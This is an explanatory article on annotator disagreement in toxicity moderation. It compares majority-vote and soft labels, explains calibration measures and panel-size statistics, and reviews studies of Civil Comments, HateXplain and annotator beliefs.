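# Learning from annotator disagreement in toxicity moderation

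## How comments are labelled, and what the majority vote leaves out

Toxicity moderation is the work of finding online comments hostile enough to drive people out of a conversation and deciding what to do with them. Platforms and news sites often receive more comments than their staff can read, so many use a toxicity classifier, which is software that gives each comment a number between 0 and 1, usually presented as the probability that the comment is toxic. Developers train these classifiers on comments that people have already judged. Those people often disagree, and developers commonly keep only the majority answer. Methods for learning from annotator disagreement train the model on the rest of the vote too. Researchers hope these methods will produce probabilities that better match how people judge comments, and reduce moderators' work by letting the software pick out the comments that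 need human review.

A widely used definition of toxicity comes from Jigsaw, a unit of Google's parent company that builds tools against online abuse. *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (Borkan, Dixon and colleagues, 2019) defines it as anything "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable" that would make someone want to leave a conversation, and calls judging it inherently subjective. Jigsaw's classifier, Perspective API, was for years the standard tool for measuring toxicity, but it will go out of service on 31 December 2026, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*.

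Software usually publishes comments with very low scores, may remove those with very high scores without anyone reading them, and holds those in between for a moderator, who can supply context the software lacks. The share of comments that reaches a moderator is the review load. Assenmacher, Niemann and colleagues (2021), in *RP-Mod & RP-Crowd*, describe a one-sided version in which a moderator checks whatever the classifier flags and everything else is published immediately. A missed abusive comment then does more harm than a needless check, so it makes sense to flag generously. Villate-Castillo, Del Ser and Sanz (2024), in *A Collaborative Content Moderation Framework for Toxicity Detection*, call such arrangements collaborative moderation, as opposed to automatic moderation, in which software and moderators do not interact.

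### The Civil Comments data

Much of the research on this subject uses comments from Civil Comments, a commenting plugin for independent news sites. According to TensorFlow's catalogue entry, the comments were posted from 2015 to 2017 on about 50 English-language sites. When the plugin shut down in 2017, its owners put the public comments in an open archive, and Jigsaw then had crowd workers label them for toxicity. The dataset contains 1,999,514 comments. Borkan and colleagues wanted the data to test whether classifiers give unfairly high toxicity scores to comments that mention groups such as gay people or Muslims. Jigsaw later released the individual votes as well, which made the data useful for studying disagreement.

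Annotators labelled each comment "very toxic", "toxic", "hard to say" or "not toxic". The main file gives each comment's vote share, the fraction of annotators who chose "very toxic" or "toxic". *Reading Between the Demographic Lines* (2020) reproduces two examples. A sneering remark about who would read a book by a woman has a vote share of 0.83, and a question about why someone assumed the nurses in a story were women has a vote share of 0. "Hard to say" lowers the vote share as much as "not toxic" does, so some of the annotators' doubt is lost before anyone takes a majority.

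Villate-Castillo and colleagues count 8,899 annotators. VentureBeat's *Jigsaw releases data set to spur development of AI* reported that between three and ten of them judged a typical comment, but that some comments went to as many as thousands, which Jigsaw attributed to its sampling and its efforts to improve accuracy. Yue and Vance (2026) arranged 1.25 million comments into reply threads in *"You" Is Not Toxic*. The median number of annotators for these comments is four, and 66% have exactly four.

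With four votes, chance has a lot of influence. Suppose 60% of all possible annotators would call a comment toxic. Four annotators drawn at random would unanimously call it toxic about 13% of the time (0.6⁴) and unanimously call it harmless about 2.6% of the time (0.4⁴).

Comments with many annotators give a steadier vote share, but they are not a random sample of the collection. Villate-Castillo and colleagues kept only comments with at least ten annotators. That left 388,151 comments, and the toxic share rose from 7.93% to 38.52%. They had also added labels from a smaller project, *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* (2022), which used 25,500 Civil Comments, two thirds of them chosen because they mentioned LGBTQ or African American people. A model that does well on this selection has been tested on comments that are far more toxic and more contested than those the news sites received.

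### From ten votes to one label

Suppose ten annotators judge each of three comments.

| Votes (toxic to not toxic) | Vote share | Majority label | Soft label (toxic, not toxic) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 to 0 | 1.0 | toxic | 1.0, 0.0 |
| 6 to 4 | 0.6 | toxic | 0.6, 0.4 |
| 4 to 6 | 0.4 | not toxic | 0.4, 0.6 |

The majority label is the single answer that most annotators gave. The first two comments get the same label, although four in ten annotators saw nothing toxic in one of them. The third comment gets a different label from the second, although changing two votes would give them the same split. To settle ties, Yue and Vance count a comment as toxic when at least half of its annotators do, so two votes are enough for the typical comment, which has four annotators.

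The soft label keeps the full distribution of answers, and the choice between the two matters because of how training works. The model gives a comment a probability p of being toxic. A formula called the loss measures how far p is from the target t, and the training procedure adjusts the model's parameters slightly to make the loss smaller, over many thousands of comments. A standard loss for this task is cross-entropy:

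loss = −[t · ln p + (1 − t) · ln(1 − p)]

With majority labels, t is 1 for both the unanimous comment and the 6 to 4 comment. The loss approaches zero only as p approaches 1, so training pushes the model towards certainty equally hard in both cases. With a soft label, t is 0.6 for the divided comment and the loss is lowest at p = 0.6, where it is 0.67. It rises to 1.85 at p = 0.99, so training discourages near-certainty about that comment.

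A model trained on majority labels can still predict intermediate probabilities when similar comments carry different labels, because it uses the same parameters for every comment. But it learns to estimate the chance that a small panel's majority would label a comment toxic, not the share of people who would. If 60% of people would call a comment toxic, a panel of five reaches a toxic majority 68% of the time, and a very large panel almost always does.

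### Calibration

Calibration is the match between a model's probabilities and what they are supposed to predict. In the ordinary sense, if a calibrated classifier gives 100 comments a probability of 0.8, about 80 of them will have a toxic majority label. In a second sense, which applies to divided comments, the probability should match the share of annotators who rated the comment toxic. VentureBeat described Jigsaw's intention in these terms, saying that if seven people in ten rate a comment toxic, a system might predict a 70% likelihood that someone will find it toxic.

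Take ten comments and the ordinary sense. A model gives five of them a probability of 0.9, and four of the five turn out to have a toxic majority. It gives the other five a probability of 0.2, and two of those have a toxic majority. The model was overconfident by 0.1 in the first group (0.9 against 0.8) and too low by 0.2 in the second (0.2 against 0.4). Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average of such gaps, weighted by the number of comments in each group:

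ECE = (5/10 × 0.1) + (5/10 × 0.2) = 0.15

In real data the probabilities rarely repeat, so researchers sort them into bins and compare averages within each bin. Many papers apply the same method to the probability of whichever answer the model chose, toxic or not.

The Brier score is calculated without the grouping. It is the average squared difference between each probability and the outcome, which is 1 for toxic and 0 for not toxic. For these ten comments, it is 0.225. Lower is better for both measures.

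A model can have a low ECE and still not be useful. Six of the ten comments have a toxic majority, so a model that predicted 0.6 for every comment would have an ECE of exactly 0 but would not help a moderator decide which comment to read first. Its Brier score would be 0.24, slightly worse than the first model's, because the Brier score also depends on how well the probabilities separate toxic comments from the others.

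Models can rank differently under the two senses of calibration. For the comment with a 6 to 4 vote, a prediction of 0.95 has a squared error of 0.0025 against the majority label and 0.1225 against the vote share. A prediction of 0.6 has a squared error of 0.16 against the majority label and zero against the vote share. Researchers who claim that a method improves calibration therefore need to state which of the two targets they used.

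*Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* (2021) found that only 50% of participants agreed about content that Perspective, a deployed classifier, scored as 90% likely to be toxic. Part of that gap may come from differences between the participants and the annotators who labelled Perspective's training data, rather than from the model.

### Annotators and moderators

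An annotator is someone paid or recruited to label comments for a dataset, and usually has no say in what happens to them. A moderator decides whether a comment stays up, under the rules of a platform or community. Most public datasets record annotators' labels, although Assenmacher and colleagues note that the largest collections from news sites record decisions by the outlets' staff.

The original Civil Comments annotators saw each comment alone, without the one it replied to. They answered a general question about toxicity, while a moderator applies the platform's own rules and may know the commenter's history. The Civil Comments files also record whether the platform approved or rejected each comment, but the toxicity labels used for training come from the annotators.

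Assenmacher and colleagues compared crowdworkers' judgements with moderators' decisions. They took 85,000 comments from the website of the *Rheinische Post*, a German newspaper whose moderators check every comment before it appears. The sample included all 7,141 comments that the moderators had blocked. Five crowdworkers judged each comment, and workers qualified by getting at least 15 of 20 test comments right. 28,833 comments were rejected by at least one of their five workers, but only 419 were rejected by all five. Whether the crowd is stricter than the moderators therefore depends on how many votes it takes to reject a comment. The more crowdworkers rejected a comment, the more likely it was that the moderators had blocked it too. Agreement among judgements was still low, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.19, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

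They also trained classifiers on each set of labels. One performance measure was the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen abusive comment above a randomly chosen acceptable one. It was 0.914 for the best model trained on the crowd's majority labels and 0.791 for the best one trained on the moderators' decisions. The authors warn against comparing the figures directly, because they balanced each training set separately. They suggest that moderators may follow more complex rules, drawing for instance on knowledge of which accounts to watch, but they did not test this. At the least, success in predicting annotators' votes is weak evidence of success in predicting what moderators will do or where they will disagree.

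### Error or information

Researchers have treated split votes in two ways. The older approach assumes that every comment has one true answer and that annotators sometimes get it wrong. *Beyond Consensus*, a survey by Xu and Jurgens (2026), traces this approach to a method that Dawid and Skene published in 1979. The method starts from provisional answers, such as the majority's, and estimates how often each annotator errs. It then recalculates the answers, giving more weight to the more reliable annotators, and repeats both steps until the results settle.

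Weighting votes by each annotator's accuracy can overturn a majority. Suppose one annotator, who is right 90% of the time, calls a comment toxic, while two who are right 60% of the time call it harmless. If both answers were equally likely beforehand, these votes are four times as probable when the comment is toxic (0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.144) as when it is not (0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.036), so the estimated chance of toxicity is 80%. Hovy and colleagues applied similar reasoning to crowdsourcing in 2013 with MACE (Multi-Annotator Competence Estimation), which helps discount people who answer carelessly or choose whatever earns the most.

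The newer approach treats disagreement among annotators as information about the comment. Xu and Jurgens trace an early statement of this view to Aroyo and Welty, who challenged the idea of a single truth in crowdsourced labels in 2015. Cabitza and colleagues developed the view in 2023 under the name perspectivism, which holds that models should take in a range of human viewpoints instead of reducing them to one correct answer. *Bias Discovery within Human Raters* (Marchiori Manerba, Guidotti and colleagues, 2022) applied this view to Jigsaw's data by examining individual ratings of comments on sensitive topics. Villate-Castillo and colleagues distinguish weak perspectivism, which collects and analyses the separate votes, from strong perspectivism, which also uses them to train and evaluate models.

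Whether disagreement counts as error or information affects what a developer should do about a 6 to 4 vote. If the split is an error, the developer needs better annotators or a better way of combining their answers. If it is information, the model should learn to predict it. A soft label is one way to do this, though it records only how many annotators chose each answer, not who they were. Perspectivists can still accept that some splits are not meaningful. Villate-Castillo and colleagues, who side with them, acknowledge that some disagreement comes from careless work or missing context. They also repeat a recommendation of at least 12 to 15 annotators per item, roughly three times as many as most comments in the Civil Comments dataset received. Xu and Jurgens distinguish systematic variation, which a model can learn, from random variation, which it cannot. A vote share alone does not show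 how much of the disagreement is of each kind.

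## What a split vote can mean

A 6 to 4 vote can have at least four causes. The comment may be ambiguous, or the annotators may lack the context that would settle its meaning. "Well done, genius" can be praise or mockery depending on the comment it answers, which the original Civil Comments annotators could not see.

Annotators may also agree on what a comment means but hold different standards. One person objects to the swearing in "this council is a damn disgrace" and another does not. Each would probably give the same answer a month later.

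Unclear instructions can lead annotators with the same standards to vote differently. Jigsaw's definition of toxicity includes anything "disrespectful", which leaves annotators to decide whether calling a minister a liar counts. Annotators also make mistakes, such as pressing the wrong button, overlooking a "not", or no longer reading carefully near the end of a long batch.

Xu and Jurgens group the sources of disagreement into data, task and annotator factors. Ambiguity and missing context are data factors, unclear instructions are a task factor, and stable differences between annotators and accidental slips are annotator factors. They also classify each source as systematic, and so learnable, or as random, as a stray click would be. For instance, they describe individual annotators' biases as stable and write that underspecified tasks lead to systematic divergence.

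Systematic variation is not always worth learning, though. Annotators answer differently when they are tired, and the order of the comments affects their answers, so the votes can contain patterns that have nothing to do with what the comments mean. Also, unless the developer supplies information about the annotators, a model can learn that mild swearing divides people but not which people object to it.

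The source of a split affects what a moderator can usefully do about it.

| Source of the split | If the same person judges again | What would reduce the split | What a moderator's review adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous text or missing context | The answer may change | Showing the context, if it exists | A look at the thread or the commenter's history |
| Stable differences between people | The answer usually stays the same | A rule that overrides personal standards | One more opinion, unless the policy settles the matter |
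| Unclear instructions | The answer often stays the same | A more specific rule | A ruling, and a reason to amend the policy |
| Slips | The answer usually changes to the intended one | A second look | Little, because the comment is easy to judge |

Real splits often have several of these causes at once. Xu and Jurgens point out that the same text can be clear under one set of instructions and ambiguous under another. For example, "The minister is a liar" is easy to label if the rules exempt criticism of politicians, but hard if they prohibit disrespect.

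### Uncertainty in the data and in the model

Machine learning researchers often describe disagreement using two kinds of uncertainty. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2019) defines aleatoric uncertainty as the part that no further information can remove, because the same input can lead to different outcomes. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge, and more information could in principle remove it.

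Suppose a model has learned, correctly, that half of all annotators would call a certain comment toxic. It still cannot predict the next annotator's answer, and this uncertainty is called aleatoric. Another comment may be full of slang that was absent from the training data. Nearly everyone who knows the slang would agree about the comment, but the model has no basis for a prediction, so its uncertainty is epistemic. The model may give both comments a probability of 0.5. *Interpreting Predictive Probabilities* (2024) examines whether a user should read such a number as a sign that both answers are plausible or as a reason not to trust the prediction.

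Villate-Castillo and colleagues describe annotator disagreement as directly related to aleatoric uncertainty. One reason, given in *Subjective Logic Encodings* (2025), is that even perfectly reliable and confident annotators may label the same item differently. That paper therefore treats disagreement as uncertainty in the item being judged, and an annotator's unreliability or lack of confidence as measurement noise. The distinction is clear in theory but harder to apply to actual votes, because a 6 to 4 split might consist of six careful answers and four careless ones.

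Much of the variation in a vote that looks aleatoric can also be removed. *Uncertainty in Natural Language Generation* (2023) argues that the source of uncertainty and whether it can be reduced are separate questions. In its example, if annotation guidelines influence how much people's answers vary, that variation belongs to the data, but rewriting the guidelines would reduce it.

Missing context is a similar case. *JUCAL* (2026), a paper on calibrating both kinds of uncertainty, explains that collecting more examples reduces epistemic uncertainty, while recording more facts about each example reduces aleatoric uncertainty on average. For a toxicity model, the parent comment is such a fact. An extra fact can still make a particular case less certain. In the paper's example, a property looks almost certain not to sell until the model learns that it is a penthouse on Park Avenue. Likewise,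 a comment that everyone finds harmless on its own may divide people who see what it replies to.

More data of the same kind does not always reduce epistemic uncertainty. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) identifies a type that only data from a different source can remove. For example, if all the annotators live in one country, another million of their votes may reveal very little about how readers elsewhere would judge the same comments.

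There is some evidence that disagreement overlaps with both aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. *Interpretable Uncertainty Routing Separating Emotion Ambiguity from Distribution Shift* (2026) compared annotators' disagreement about the emotions in photographs of faces with a model's scores for each kind of uncertainty. The rank correlation with disagreement was 0.657 for the aleatoric score and 0.586 for the epistemic score, where 1 would mean that both measures put the photographs in the same order. If disagreement were purely aleatoric and the scores separated the two kinds cleanly, the gap should be wider. However, the scores may not separate them cleanly, and results for faces may not apply to comments. For text, *Your Model is Overconfident, and Other Lies We Tell Ourselves* (2025) notes that some studies find an overlap between human disagreement and model uncertainty while others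 dispute it.

### What a few votes can measure

*Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (Inoshita, 2026) defines a comment's true vote share as the probability that an annotator drawn at random from a given population would choose a label, given a particular guideline, context and set of labels. Changing the population, guideline, context or set of labels can change the share. Even with all four fixed, the recorded votes are only a small sample.

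Suppose that 30% of all possible annotators would call a comment toxic. Three annotators drawn at random return a toxic majority if all three call it toxic (0.3³ = 0.027) or if exactly two do (3 × 0.3² × 0.7 = 0.189). Together that makes 21.6%. The same calculation for larger panels gives these figures:

| Annotators | Toxic majority | Tie | Unanimous either way |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 21.6% | impossible | 37.0% |
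| 4 | 8.4% | 26.5% | 24.8% |
| 10 | 4.7% | 10.3% | 2.8% |
| 12 | 3.9% | 7.9% | 1.4% |

If 30% of people would call a comment toxic and 70% would not, more than a third of three-person panels would still vote unanimously on it. Comments in Civil Comments typically have four annotators. With four annotators and ties counted as toxic, as they are for Yue and Vance, the same comment would be labeled toxic 35% of the time.

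Small panels also understate disagreement on average. A simple measure of disagreement is v × (1 − v), where v is the vote share. It is 0 for a unanimous vote and 0.25 for an even split. For this comment, the true value is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. Three annotators split 2 to 1, in either direction, 63% of the time, which gives 0.22. Otherwise they are unanimous, which gives 0. The average is 0.14, a third too low. With n annotators, the average is too low by a fraction of 1/n, so ten annotators understate this measure by a tenth.

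Inoshita estimated how often even a perfect classifier would fail to match a randomly chosen annotator, using texts labelled for emotion by an average of 3.41 annotators each. With seven emotion categories, the estimate ranged from 25.8% to 39.1%, depending on the statistical correction for small panels. The only conclusion that passed all of the study's checks was that at least about 33% of a representative classifier's errors were unavoidable. Most of the uncertainty about the texts' ambiguity remained.

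Slips, by contrast, make comments look more contested than they are. Suppose nobody considers a comment toxic, but each annotator has a 5% chance of pressing the wrong button. A panel of four will include at least one toxic vote 18.5% of the time, and a panel of ten will include one 40% of the time. Larger panels therefore make perfect agreement rarer, even for clear comments.

Larger panels make it easier to tell a slip on a clear comment from real disagreement. In a collection with nine clear comments for every comment that 30% of people find toxic, about 79% of the comments with one toxic vote out of four would be clear comments with a slip. Among those with three toxic votes out of ten, only about 26% would be. These proportions depend on the assumed slip rate and mix of comments, but when most comments are clear, even rare slips can account for most of the lone dissenting votes on a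 panel of four.

Cabitza, Campagner and Basile (2023) write in *Toward a Perspectivist Turn in Ground Truthing for Predictive Computing* that recruiting at least 12 annotators for a question with two possible answers allows statistically significant majorities to emerge. A majority is significant if the vote would be unlikely in an evenly divided population. Four annotators cannot meet the usual 5% standard even when they all agree, because four tosses of a fair coin land the same way 12.5% of the time. Twelve annotators can meet it with a vote of 10 to 2 (3.9%), but not with 9 to 3 (14.6%).

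That advice concerns finding a majority, which takes fewer votes than measuring how divided people are. For the comment that 30% find toxic, twelve annotators would return a significant majority only about a quarter of the time. A developer who kept only comments with significant majorities would discard most comments of this kind, which a model needs to learn about disagreement. Estimating the share to within ten percentage points, with 95% confidence, would take about 80 annotators. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) likewise write in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* that representing a population's beliefs about each item requires "dozens, if not hundreds" of annotators. They cite a toxicity study that recruited 641 people but had them judge only 15 examples.

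Few developers can afford to collect many votes on every comment. A model can make up for some of the missing votes by learning from many similar comments, since random errors in individual votes partly cancel out. It cannot correct an error that affects the votes on all those comments, such as one caused by an unclear instruction.

### The objection from a single policy

A platform could argue that its moderators are supposed to apply its policy whatever they personally think. On this view, when ten annotators split 6 to 4, some of them have misapplied the policy, and training a model to reproduce the split teaches it their mistakes.

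Röttger and colleagues distinguish between descriptive annotation, in which annotators give their own judgement, and prescriptive annotation, in which they apply one belief set out in guidelines. A split in a descriptive dataset may reflect a real difference of opinion or an error. In a prescriptive dataset, it means that annotators applied the guidelines incorrectly or that the guidelines were inadequate. Röttger and colleagues say that companies need prescriptive labels to train moderation models, and mention the 300 pages of guidelines for Facebook's moderators that a whistleblower shared in 2021.

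They also tested how much the instructions matter. They randomly assigned 60 annotators to three groups of 20, and every group judged whether the same 200 Twitter posts were hateful. One group said whether they personally felt a post was hateful. Another used detailed guidelines to decide whether it met the criteria for hate speech. A control group also decided whether it met the criteria, but had only a short definition.

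| Instructions | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Personal judgement | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Criteria with detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| Criteria with a short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

In one experiment, detailed guidelines cut average disagreement to 6.3%, from 27.5% in the control group. Merely telling people to apply criteria did not help. The control group disagreed about much the same posts as the group giving personal opinions, so annotators with little guidance seem to fall back on their own views.

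This strongly supports the objection for datasets like Civil Comments, because their annotators applied a general definition rather than any site's policy. A model trained on their votes can learn which comments divide the public, but many of those comments might be easy to judge for a moderator with a detailed rulebook. Sending them all for review could waste the moderator's time.

The objection is weaker against splits that remain after annotators have learned the policy. Policies rely on open terms such as "harassment" or "credible threat", and annotators must use their own judgement where the guidelines don't settle whether a comment fits them. Röttger and colleagues accept that guidelines can only approximate a clear answer for every case, and note that even extensive legal definitions of hate speech leave room for interpretation. If annotators who know the rule keep disagreeing about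 the same kind of comment, the most likely explanation is that the rule does not settle it. Those comments are good candidates for review, and policy writers can use them to find the passage that needs work.

High agreement does not prove that a policy is working well, either, because annotators can share a bias and misapply a rule in the same way. Röttger and colleagues cite research on racial bias in hate speech labels, in which targeted instructions reduced the bias without eliminating it. So a comment can need a second look even when every annotator gave it the same label.

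### What would show genuine ambiguity

Evidence that a split vote reflects genuine ambiguity has to come from something other than the split. *Revisiting Active Learning under (Human) Label Variation* (Gruber, Alber et al., 2025) warns that it is circular to conclude that toxicity is subjective because people disagree about it, and then to explain their disagreement by saying that toxicity is subjective.

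If a split vote reflects real disagreement, it should persist as more people from the same population vote, which rules out sampling chance. It should also persist after annotators receive the full policy and whatever context a moderator would have. If it disappears then, the cause was an unclear instruction or a missing fact.

To rule out slips, researchers need to know why annotators chose their labels. Gruber and colleagues describe a procedure that Weber-Genzel and colleagues used in 2024 for a different task, judging whether one sentence follows from another. Annotators explained their labels, and each label and explanation was then judged for validity in a second round. If people accept, on reflection, the explanations for both answers to a toxicity question, the split is hard to dismiss as carelessness. If the dissenters withdraw their answers, the split probably came from a mistake.

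Telling ambiguity apart from stable differences between annotators requires the same people to judge the same comment more than once. Gruber and colleagues link ambiguity to variation both between annotators and within a single annotator's answers. If individuals waver between two readings of a comment, the text is probably ambiguous. If people disagree with each other but each gives the same answer every time, as can happen with a purely subjective question, they more likely hold different standards. Such a split can still be worth predicting, but more context will not resolve it.

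These tests can be applied to the Instagram comments that Bisharat, Skees and colleagues (2026) studied in *Calibrate, Don't Retrain*. Five crowd workers had graded each comment for cyberbullying, using a prescriptive rubric with examples, and could see the surrounding thread. Of 9,553 comments that a majority considered cyberbullying and that had a single most common severity level, only 4.1% received the same level from all five workers. Bisharat and colleagues conclude that the remaining disagreement comes from the subjectivity of the task, not from vague instructions.

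The rubric and the thread make unclear instructions and missing context less likely explanations, but do not rule them out. A rubric with examples can still leave gaps, and five votes per comment are few. The scale can also split votes, because people who agree that a comment is bullying may disagree about whether it is "mild" or "moderate". Xu and Jurgens cite evidence that finer scales produce more variation than yes-or-no labels. The dataset does not record which worker cast which vote, so it cannot show whether some workers consistently graded more harshly than others.

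## Studies of annotators: who disagrees, about what, and how consistently

Studies of datasets with thousands of comments have found that some kinds of comment divide annotators far more often than others, and that some groups of annotators give higher toxicity ratings than others. Researchers know much less about how often annotators contradict themselves when they rate the same comment twice, which makes it hard to tell a lasting difference of opinion from a rating that would have changed the next day.

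### Which comments divide people

Leonardelli, Menini and colleagues (2021), in *Agreeing to Disagree*, had crowd workers judge whether tweets about Covid-19, the 2020 US election and Black Lives Matter were offensive. To include plenty of hard cases, they first ran five classifiers on 400,000 tweets and took equal numbers on which the classifiers split 5 to 0, 4 to 1 and 3 to 2. Five American workers then judged each selected tweet. In the final dataset of 10,753 tweets, the workers were unanimous on 42%, split 4 to 1 on 29% and 3 to 2 on 28%.

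Ordinary tweets are less divisive. Leonardelli and colleagues compared the classifiers' votes with the workers' votes and estimated that five workers would agree unanimously on 69% of the 400,000 tweets and split 3 to 2 on only 12%. Most of that agreement concerns harmless tweets. They estimated that workers would be unanimous on 74% of the tweets with a "not offensive" majority, compared with 30% of those with an "offensive" majority.

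Many of the tweets that split annotators 3 to 2 contained a "this" or "they" with nothing to refer to, anger with no particular target, or a rhetorical question. Leonardelli and colleagues concluded that annotators had interpreted these tweets differently, and that carelessness was not the main cause of the disagreement. As a check, they trained BERT, a widely used language model, on 900 of the tweets, first with the majority labels and then with random ones. Its F1, a score from 0 to 1 that falls when a classifier misses offensive tweets or flags harmless ones, was 0.639 with the majority labels and 0.505 with the random ones. The majority label on a 3 to 2 tweet is therefore better than a random one. The test cannot show whether the two dissenters had a reasonable interpretation, because the result would be similar if they had made mistakes.

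Disputed tweets are also much harder to classify. A model trained on the clearer tweets had an F1 of 0.860 on unanimous tweets and 0.574 on tweets that split annotators 3 to 2. Leonardelli and colleagues then collected new votes on 1,173 tweets from OffensEval 2020, a competition in which most systems had scored above 0.90. About 90% of those tweets were unanimous or split 4 to 1. On the 3 to 2 tweets, the systems averaged 0.656. The researchers also trained BERT to identify ambiguous tweets, but it performed poorly. This result is preliminary, but it matters for any method that depends on predicting disagreement.

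*Why Don't You Do It Right?* (Sandri, Leonardelli and colleagues, 2023) investigated why annotators disagreed about these tweets. A linguist read 2,574 tweets with at least one dissenting vote and chose a main cause for each disagreement.

| Main cause | Tweets | Share | Typical case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subjectivity | 1,699 | 66% | Swearing, or a divisive political claim |
| Ambiguity | 503 | 20% | Sarcasm, metaphor or a rhetorical question |
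| Missing information | 360 | 14% | A reply without the message it answers |
| Sloppy annotation | 12 | 0.5% | A plainly harmless tweet marked offensive |

These shares are based on a linguist's inferences from the text, since nobody asked the annotators for their reasons. The guidelines treat personal bias as a likely cause when a tweet concerns a divisive topic, and every tweet in this dataset came from a search for one of three divisive topics. A second linguist classified 200 of the tweets and agreed moderately with the first (Cohen's kappa of 0.591). The table counts only the first cause listed for each tweet, though about 40% of the tweets had more than one.

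The figure for sloppy annotation, 12 of the 2,574 splits, is almost certainly too low. A linguist can recognise a slip only when the tweet is so clear that no other explanation fits. Leonardelli and colleagues rejected any batch in which a worker got a test tweet wrong, but they kept workers who matched the experts on as few as 70% of the test tweets. They had chosen those tweets because three linguists agreed on them, so the workers they kept could get up to 30% of clear tweets wrong.

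Sandri and colleagues also found that different causes of disagreement create different problems for a classifier. On tweets where annotators disagreed over swearing, F1 was 0.89 for the offensive class and 0.40 for the non-offensive class, because the classifier tended to treat any swear word as offensive. They then trained a model to predict the level of agreement as well as offensiveness. On tweets in the subjectivity group, this raised F1 from 0.688 to at most 0.692, which was not a statistically significant gain.

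### The border between hateful and offensive

People can also agree that a post is bad and disagree about how bad. Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026), in *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, examined HateXplain, a collection of 20,148 posts. Three crowd workers had labelled each post as hate speech, offensive or normal. They disagreed about 950 of the 1,892 posts in the test set. On 405 of those (42.6%), nobody chose "normal", so they disagreed only about whether the post was hate speech or offensive.

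Annotators disagreed on 67.9% of posts with an "offensive" majority, 50.5% of those with a hate speech majority and 35.5% of those with a normal majority. Muhumuza and colleagues take this as a sign that annotators draw the line between offence and hatred in different places. But some of the pattern would appear on any three-point scale, because the middle option can be confused with the option on either side.

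A dataset with a yes-or-no toxicity label would not record these 405 disputes, since both answers count as toxic, but it would still record the other 545. Civil Comments also merges "toxic" and "very toxic" when it calculates the vote share. The choice of scale therefore greatly affects how much disagreement there is to learn from, as it did for the Instagram comments, where five workers agreed about severity only 4.1% of the time.

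The HateXplain workers also highlighted the words that led them to their answers. To compare two workers' highlights, Muhumuza and colleagues divided the number of words both had highlighted by the number that at least one had highlighted. Two workers who highlight four words each, with two in common, score 2/6, or 0.33. Among pairs who disagreed about whether a post was hateful or offensive, 73.1% scored at least 0.3, 58.2% scored above 0.5, and some had highlighted exactly the same words.

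This is good evidence against the idea that one of the two had usually not read the post, but weaker evidence that they held different standards. The average overlap was about the same for pairs who chose the same label (0.568) as for pairs who chose different labels (0.586). In a short post containing a slur, nearly everyone will highlight the slur. Two people can also highlight the same phrase and disagree about whether it is a joke, which would make the text ambiguous. Muhumuza and colleagues accept that, with three votes per post, a 2 to 1 split may still be one person's mistake.

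They then trained three BERT models. One learned from majority labels and another from soft labels. The third had a separate output for each of the 106 annotators who had labelled at least 50 training posts, and averaged those outputs to make a prediction.

| | Majority labels | Soft labels | Separate annotators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on unanimous posts | 80.1% | 80.2% | 82.6% |
| Accuracy on disputed posts | 57.9% | 57.7% | 54.5% |
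| Gap, in percentage points | 22.2 | 22.5 | 28.1 |
| Accuracy on disputed posts with an "offensive" majority | 45.4% | 46.2% | 24.5% |
| Average confidence in wrong answers at the hateful/offensive border | 0.71 | 0.65 | 0.50 |

Muhumuza and colleagues conclude that better training cannot solve the problem and that annotation itself has to change. The gap alone does not justify that conclusion, because accuracy here means matching the majority of three people. If 70% of all possible annotators would choose one label and 30% another for every post, a perfect model would always predict the more popular label. On posts where three annotators split 2 to 1, it would match the majority 70% of the time, because in the remaining cases two of the three chose the less popular label. On unanimous posts, it would match 93% of the time. Even a perfect model would therefore show a gap of 23 points.

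The comparison also does not show that soft labels failed, because the experiment did not measure how closely each model's probabilities matched the vote share. The confidence figures are more relevant. The soft-label model was less confident in its wrong answers than the majority-label model, and the model with separate annotators was less confident still. A better calibrated model would show this pattern, but so would one that was less confident about everything, and averaging 106 outputs tends to lower confidence. To distinguish these explanations, the researchers would have to compare confidence with accuracy on all the posts, including those the models classified correctly.

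### Which annotators disagree

In *Annotators with Attitudes*, which Röttger and colleagues cite, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) studied how annotators' beliefs affect their ratings. They asked 641 American participants how offensive and how racist each of 15 posts was, and then gave them questionnaires about their attitudes. Five of the posts were anti-Black, five contained swearing not aimed at any group, and five were inoffensive posts in African American English.

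Participants' beliefs correlated most strongly with their ratings of the anti-Black posts. The higher participants scored on a scale of racist beliefs, the less racist they rated these posts (a correlation of −0.57, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship). Those who thought hate speech does serious harm gave higher ratings (0.53), and conservatives gave lower ones (−0.44). But conservatives found swearing somewhat more offensive than liberals did (0.17), as did people with traditional values (0.25). Beliefs correlated only very weakly with ratings of posts in African American English, with a correlation of 0.09 between racist beliefs and rating these posts as racist.

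Annotators therefore cannot be ranked from lenient to strict, since the same person may be lenient about one kind of comment and strict about another. A disagreement score does not show this, because an anti-Black remark and a harmless sentence with a swear word could both have a vote share of 0.5 even though mostly different people objected to each.

Participants' ratings varied less with their race than with their beliefs. Black participants rated the anti-Black posts slightly more offensive than white participants did (3.85 versus 3.59 out of 5). The two groups' ratings of posts in African American English did not differ significantly, although Sap and colleagues had expected white participants to find these posts more offensive.

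These correlations overstate how well beliefs predict a single rating, because each uses a participant's average rating over five posts, which smooths out much of the variation between answers. In a second study, closer to ordinary annotation, 173 people rated 571 posts, with six ratings per post. Several of the same associations reappeared, including the one between racist beliefs and lower ratings of anti-Black posts. Both studies asked for personal opinions, and detailed guidelines like those Röttger and colleagues tested would probably reduce the differences.

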